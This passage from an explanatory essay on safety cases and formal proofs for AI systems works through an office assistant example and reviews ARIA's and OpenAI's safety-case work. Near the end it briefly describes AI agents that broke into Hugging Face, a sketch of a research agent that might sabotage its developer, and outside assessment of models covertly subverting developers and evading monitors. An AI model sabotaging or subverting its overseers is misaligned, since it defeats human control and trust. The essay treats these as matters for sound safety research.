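Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, where he led the Safeguarded AI programme. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Nine teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees in practical settings. One Oxford team planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the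 power grid, and another planned to analyse AI systems that run business processes.

The original plan also included £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning needed for AI systems with verifiable guarantees. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, this work was to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists it as cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot". In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders said a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before because they expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon. They also thought that, more likely than not, they would have selected none of the applicants.

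The programme has since changed direction. Nora Ammann is now its director, and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor. ARIA says it now plans to build a broader set of mathematical assurance tools and apply them to cybersecurity, with microelectronics another likely early use. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports that Dalrymple warned in an interview with *The Guardian* that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. He advised concentrating on technical work to control and reduce the harm.

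None of these accounts describes a deployed AI system with a proved guarantee against deception, bad advice or biological harm. Dantas and colleagues found no approach for AI agents that kept the agent useful while being sound, complete, scalable and faithful to what people meant. Proofs about deployed machines generally cover narrower properties. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used a formal tool to check part of its landing computer's design for every permitted input. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, and about half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software.

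Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start, because many of its harms are typed actions inside computers. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to write a specification requiring valid credentials for access to a computer. Somebody still has to decide how to handle a stolen password, which is a valid credential used by the wrong person.

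## What a safety case adds to a proof

The office assistant's makers now have a proof about their checking program, some test results and a list of assumptions. They also know of at least one harm, the allergic reaction, that the proof doesn't cover. Whoever approves the release has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough given all this. A *safety case* sets out the reasoning for that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument.

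Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when engineers first had to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe. Since the 1990s engineers have usually arranged the explanation as a tree, with one main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter version of this practice, which they also call Assurance 2.0. (They write "assurance case", a broader term that covers security as well as safety.)

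### The parts of a safety case

- A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false, such as "the assistant sends no confidential content to outsiders".
- *Evidence* is an observation, a test result or a document that supports a claim directly.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim.
- The *scope* fixes the version, users, place and period that the main claim covers.
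- A *defeater* is a reason why the argument could fail.

Some defeaters weaken the evidence without contradicting the claim. For example, if the engineers have rewritten the parser since last year, a report that last year's version leaked nothing is poor evidence about this year's. Other defeaters, such as a log entry showing that the merger plan was emailed to a supplier, contradict the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to record every defeater they find and what they did about it. The engineers may show that the doubt was mistaken, or change the system or the argument. They may also accept a small remaining doubt if they have examined it and consciously decided to accept it.

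Assurance 2.0 also requires the steps of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, which means that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. In many existing safety cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Suppose the engineers say that their tests were sound because they judged the results correctly, followed the right procedure and tested the same software that the company will release. This step is deductive only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineers add that condition as a *side claim*, which needs its own evidence. If they have none, the side claim stays in the diagram, where readers can see that it is unsupported.

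The five-premise argument from a theorem to a safe system is already deductive, but its fifth premise, that the property covers the harms that matter, depends on a list of harms. The safety case therefore needs a side claim that the list is complete, and this is probably its hardest claim to support.

Good evidence for a claim should also be unlikely if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody minds the failures along the way, so the report should state that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures. They describe a measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, of how strongly evidence e supports a claim c:

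(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the assistant leaks nothing in a month's trial. A sound checker would certainly pass, but a faulty one might have a 90% chance of passing too, because few ordinary emails would expose the fault. The measure is then 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. If a faulty checker would have only a 10% chance of withstanding a month of attacks by a capable AI agent, the measure for passing that test is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. (These percentages are invented.) In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would accept "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, since the main benefit comes from asking the question.

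### Where the theorem enters

A security theorem has the form

if A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then P.

For the office assistant, P is the rule that no email goes to an outside address unless it is labeled "public", and the assumptions include effect exclusivity. A machine-checked proof is excellent evidence that P holds if the assumptions do, but the safety case has to show that P holds. Each assumption therefore becomes a further claim that needs its own evidence. The published list of seL4's assumptions is useful partly because a customer can copy it into a safety case almost line by line.

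The proof gives the company strong support for a claim that testing could never establish, that the checker's design obeys the rule for every possible email. The company is also left with a page of unsupported claims, but it depended on most of these assumptions before anyone proved anything. Testing the checker, like proving its design correct, reveals little about emails that bypass it.

Some of the evidence has to come from suppliers. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier guarantees correct information under certain assumptions, some of which concern signals from other components. The suppliers of those components can guarantee the signals in their own assurance cases, and the machine's manufacturer checks that the guarantees and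 assumptions match. No supplier can guarantee that a worker's clothes will let an infrared camera detect body heat, so that assumption becomes a restriction on how the machine may be used, which might include what workers wear.

The assistant's makers could similarly ask the mail provider for evidence about forwarding, and the maker of the labelling software for evidence about labels. The second request may well be hard to meet if the labelling software was trained on examples. Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022 that models for common classification tasks misclassified between one case in ten and one in a thousand. The strictest level in the safety standard they discuss allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If the assistant writes 20,000 emails a year and the software mislabels one in a thousand, about 20 will have the wrong label.

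The claim "every label matches the contents" is then false, however good the proof is. The company could instead make a claim about how often labels are wrong, and limit the damage from wrong labels by treating everything that draws on certain folders as confidential.

### A case for the office assistant

Nobody can judge the main claim of a safety case until it has a scope. For example, the claim might be that version 1.0 of the assistant will be acceptably safe for the next 12 months while 400 employees of one company use it to read files and send email. This claim would not cover making payments or answering customers directly. Managers, not engineers, have to decide how much risk is "acceptable".

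The table gives the claims beneath this one, with evidence that a reviewer could reasonably accept and one defeater for each.

| Claim | Acceptable evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: the rule about labels and addresses expresses what the company means by confidentiality | Approval by the security officer and a lawyer; a comparison with past leaks; a second team's separate definition | A client's contract forbids some insiders to see its files |
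| Non-triviality: the rule restricts real behaviour and leaves the assistant useful | An example run that sends an outside email; an unsafe version that fails the proof; results on realistic tasks | A blanket exception labels every summary "public" |
| Design: the checker obeys the rule for every email | A machine-checked proof | The proof tool has a fault |
| Code: the released program matches the design | A proof about the code, or tests and review that concentrate on its connections to other software | The parser reads only the first of two recipients |
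| Environment: the proof's assumptions hold at this company | Marked test messages; attacks by a capable AI agent; the mail provider's assurance case | A former contractor still has an inside address |
| Uncovered harms: harm that the rule doesn't mention is rare enough to accept | A trial in which people check the messages; a list of harms with contributions from several departments | The checkers lacked the facts to recognize a dangerous mistake |
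| Operation: staff notice failures and deal with them | Drills; a named person on call; records of response times | Alarms go to an employee who has left |
| Change: the other claims stay true after updates | A list of changes that require new evidence; a record of who approved each change | A supplier replaces the language model without telling anyone |

The triviality tests supply most of the evidence in the second row, and the monitors on each assumption help with the environment and operation.

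The client's contract shows how a defeater can improve the case by raising a problem that nobody would have found by studying the proof. If the contract forbids the sales team to see the client's files, a rule about outside addresses isn't enough to protect those files. The engineers could add a rule about inside recipients and prove the checker correct again, or they could keep the assistant out of the client's folder and record that restriction in the scope. If the lawyer rereads the contract and finds that it permits access after all, the doubt stays on record with her answer.

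The parser's fault is easier to miss. If an email is addressed to Carol and a supplier, but the parser passes only Carol's address to the checker, the checker correctly approves an email to Carol. The mail server then sends the email to both. The checker has done what the theorem guarantees, so the engineers have to look for this fault in the code around the checker.

Definitions of unacceptable behaviour also change as people see the system at work. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who doesn't realize that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure one. A company should expect its first definition to be incomplete and decide in advance who may revise it.

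*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may not control updates to the language model inside its product, because the model belongs to somebody else. Such a company can't freeze the configuration it assessed, though an aircraft manufacturer might. If the office assistant got a new language model, the evidence about its design would still hold, since the proof allows the model to output anything. But the company would have to repeat its trial for harms the proof doesn't cover, because those results came from the old model. A good safety case records which evidence depends on which component, so that an update doesn't require a whole new assessment.

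### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the engineers and their reviewers estimate the chance that each of four conditions fails during the year. The figures are invented.

| What could be wrong | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The specification is inadequate or trivial | 2% |
| The code doesn't match the design | 1% |
| The environment breaks one of the assumptions, including after a change | 5% |
| The proof tool accepted a faulty proof | 0.1% |

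The chance that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the doubts:

2% + 1% + 5% + 0.1% = 8.1%.

This bound holds however the failures are related. Bloomfield and Rushby describe adding doubts in this way as sound but often highly conservative. Here it isn't far off. If the four failures are independent, the exact figure is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 7.9%.

If the other three failures occurred only when the environment also failed, the figure would be 5%, which is the lowest possible.

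A perfect proof tool would reduce the bound only from 8.1% to 8.0%, whereas halving the doubt about the environment would reduce it to 5.6%. If both improvements cost the same, the company should pay for more attempts to bypass the checker.

The 8.1% is not the chance of a leak, because a former contractor might have an inside address to which the assistant never writes. The calculation also covers only the rule about confidential email, so it does not give the company 91.9% confidence that the assistant is safe.

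Harms the proof doesn't cover need a separate estimate. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the assistant's messages and find no harmful mistakes. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, they would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none, so they can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. At 20,000 messages a year, there could still be almost 20 harmful ones. The estimate also depends on what the reviewers knew. If none of them knew the recipe, they would have passed the email that told Dan the satay was safe.

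Adding these two results together would make no sense because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. The second concerns *aleatory* uncertainty, or chance in the world, such as which messages will go wrong. The 8.1% mostly concerns *epistemic* uncertainty, or gaps in people's knowledge, such as whether a hidden route around the checker exists. Sending more messages will reveal more chance mistakes, but it won't change whether the hidden route exists.

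Adding up the doubts about each claim works badly for long arguments. With twenty claims and a 5% doubt about each, the sum is 100%, which is useless as a bound. Even if the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is only 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommend roughly the same high confidence in every claim. Their later technical report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combines claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

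### A component that may be perfect

Suppose the company adds an ordinary filter that reads every outgoing email and blocks anything that looks confidential. A forbidden email now gets out only if both the filter and the proved checker miss it. The company can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often this happens, because an oddly worded summary of the merger plan might be hard for both to catch.

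Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) showed how to multiply probabilities safely when one component is simple enough, and analysed thoroughly enough, to be *possibly perfect*. A perfect component never fails in operation. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* adds that perfection means correctness with respect to the critical claims in the assurance case rather than the specification, which may itself be flawed.

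Nobody has to be sure that the component is perfect. Let q be the chance that the checker is not perfect, and p the chance that the filter misses a randomly chosen forbidden email. Then

P(both miss the email) ≤ p × q.

The multiplication is valid because perfection is a property of the checker as a whole and doesn't vary from one email to the next. The checker can fail only if it is imperfect, and an email that is hard for the filter doesn't affect whether the checker is perfect.

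The safety case provides an estimate of q, since the checker can fail only if one of the four conditions fails. With p at one in a thousand and q at 8.1%, the bound is 0.0081%, or roughly one forbidden email in 12,000. A test of the checker's miss rate couldn't replace q here, because multiplying two miss rates requires assuming that the failures are independent.

The chance that a system is perfect also matters in the long run. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* notes that a single system may go its whole life without a failure. Enough forbidden emails will eventually defeat the filter, whereas the proved checker has at most an 8.1% chance of failing during the year, even if attackers send it a million. This is perhaps the best reason to get a proof when test results are already good.

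The calculation has a weakness in the estimates themselves. An assessor doesn't know p and q exactly, and a single mistake could make both estimates too low. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, distinguish this dependence between an assessor's beliefs from dependence between the components' failures. Littlewood and Rushby showed that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a cautious bound. In outline, if C is the chance of a shared mistake so serious that neither safeguard can be relied on, the bound becomes

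C + (1 − C) × p × q,

where p and q are now the estimates for the case in which there is no such mistake. If C is 1%, the bound is just over 1%, and almost all of it comes from the shared mistake. The office assistant could easily have one. If the company forgot to include salary records in its definition of confidential data, neither the filter nor the checker would look for them.

An attacker who tries many wordings can also push p towards 1, leaving the company with little more protection than the checker alone provides.

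Littlewood and Rushby extended the analysis to monitored systems of a kind proposed for aircraft, in which a monitor watches the component that does the work. The monitor can fail by stepping in when it shouldn't (a fault of commission) as well as by not stepping in when it should (a fault of omission). The office's checker would make a fault of commission if it blocked an urgent message about a gas leak. A calculation that counts only leaked secrets would leave out that harm.

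### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable AI models to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In 2026 OpenAI began applying the idea to training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (*Reinforcement learning* trains an AI model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but treats that as "an aspirational north star" because unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

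The guidelines combine technical measures with rules for managers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and run monitors that can pause training before harm occurs. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior leaders should review each safety case and each have a veto. The leaders in charge of the training run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. This rule is sensible because a manager who signs a document without reading it usually faces no consequences.

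OpenAI has since gone beyond guidelines. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

These measures rely on tests, monitoring, review and isolation. Neither the two posts nor the press accounts mention a formal proof, though engineers could try to prove that the network controls used for isolation permit no connection to the internet. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A complete safety case that followed them would therefore support a claim about a training run, and a customer who wanted to deploy the resulting model in an office would need another safety case.

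Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, do give formal proof a place in the reusable templates they proposed in January 2026. The templates include three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. Formal methods are one of these families, and others include experiments, expert judgement and operational data. A developer can also argue by comparison, showing that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. In Dan's case, the company might show that the assistant makes fewer mistakes about allergens than the staff who used to answer such questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may ever have certified the old arrangement as safe.

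Goemans and colleagues, with contributions from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote a template for *inability* arguments. The main claim is that an AI model isn't capable of causing serious harm, in this case through cyberattacks, and the evidence comes mostly from tests of what the model can do. Lee and colleagues explain that developers need such tests because they can't work out a large model's abilities by analysis. An inability argument would be hard to make for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

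In 2025, researchers at the Institute also sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through debate, a game in which AI models challenge each other's answers. The sketch depends on four claims: the agent has become good at the game, being good at the game makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Mathematical results about debate could support the second claim, so this example comes closest to using a theorem. But those results concern idealized games, and the researchers presented the sketch as a guide to unsolved problems rather than as a case for releasing any existing agent.

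In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, called OpenAI's guidelines a good list that would put the company far ahead of its current practice. He doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about "the enumeration pattern", apparently meaning arguing from a list of known risks. This worry also applies to the office assistant, because its safety case for harms the proof doesn't cover depends on the quality of its list.

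### Objections and independent challenge

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may notice supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this confirmation bias is a natural concern, and say that outside reviewers often arrive late and visit only occasionally. They suggest assigning a second team to write a *countercase*, an argument that the main claim is false. This team's job is easier because it needs only one strong defeater. For the office assistant, the team might look through old accounts for a former contractor's address, or try sending an email to two people at once.

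Counting defeaters is a less useful way to measure confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of the form x|y, where y is the number of defeaters the team has identified and x is the number it has resolved. A score of 6|7 looks good even if the unresolved defeater is a log entry for a leaked merger plan. A team could also improve its score by inventing trivial defeaters and resolving them, without making the assistant any safer.

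Another objection is that a safety case can become paperwork that nobody uses to find danger. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but it missed the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that writing the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of successful flying.

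Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, with more work by the people who operate the equipment. At a company with a verified checker, everyone may assume that the assistant is safe because of the proof, just as people assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for years. They may then fill in the section on forwarding rules without checking any of the rules. A reviewer can guard against this by asking which defeaters led the engineers to change something, because a search that led to no changes was probably not serious.

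The numbers attract criticism too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case and got implausible results from every one by slightly changing its inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is a much simpler special case, because it first requires a sound, mostly deductive argument and only then multiplies confidence or adds doubts. This answers the objection to the arithmetic but doesn't explain where the 5% for the environment came from.

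Invented figures can still be useful for comparison. If the estimates of doubt about specification, code and environment were each five times too high, the corrected figures would add up to 1.6%, and the proof tool's 0.1% would still be a small part of the total. The advice to work on the environment first would hardly change. But a manager who approved the assistant because 8.1% is below some 10% limit would be relying on accuracy that the estimates don't have. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers logical soundness, probability, the response to challenges and the remaining risks, so a favourable probability can't make up for an unanswered objection.

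Someone also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about preventing the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks, and finds that the framework leaves such thresholds to practitioners. In its example, a developer has evidence that its process can detect misuse but serious doubt about whether it does so in time. The paper interprets Bloomfield and Rushby as advising the developer to set the doubt aside and weigh the remaining evidence. This seems risky if detection is only useful when it's prompt. An alarm a week after the merger plan leaks may help with the investigation, but it doesn't support a claim that the company prevents leaks.

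Most of these replies depend on challenge by people who don't answer to the developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert work by an AI model against its developers' intentions:

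- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- OpenAI's models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Anyone who relies on the safety case can then treat that point as an unresolved defeater.
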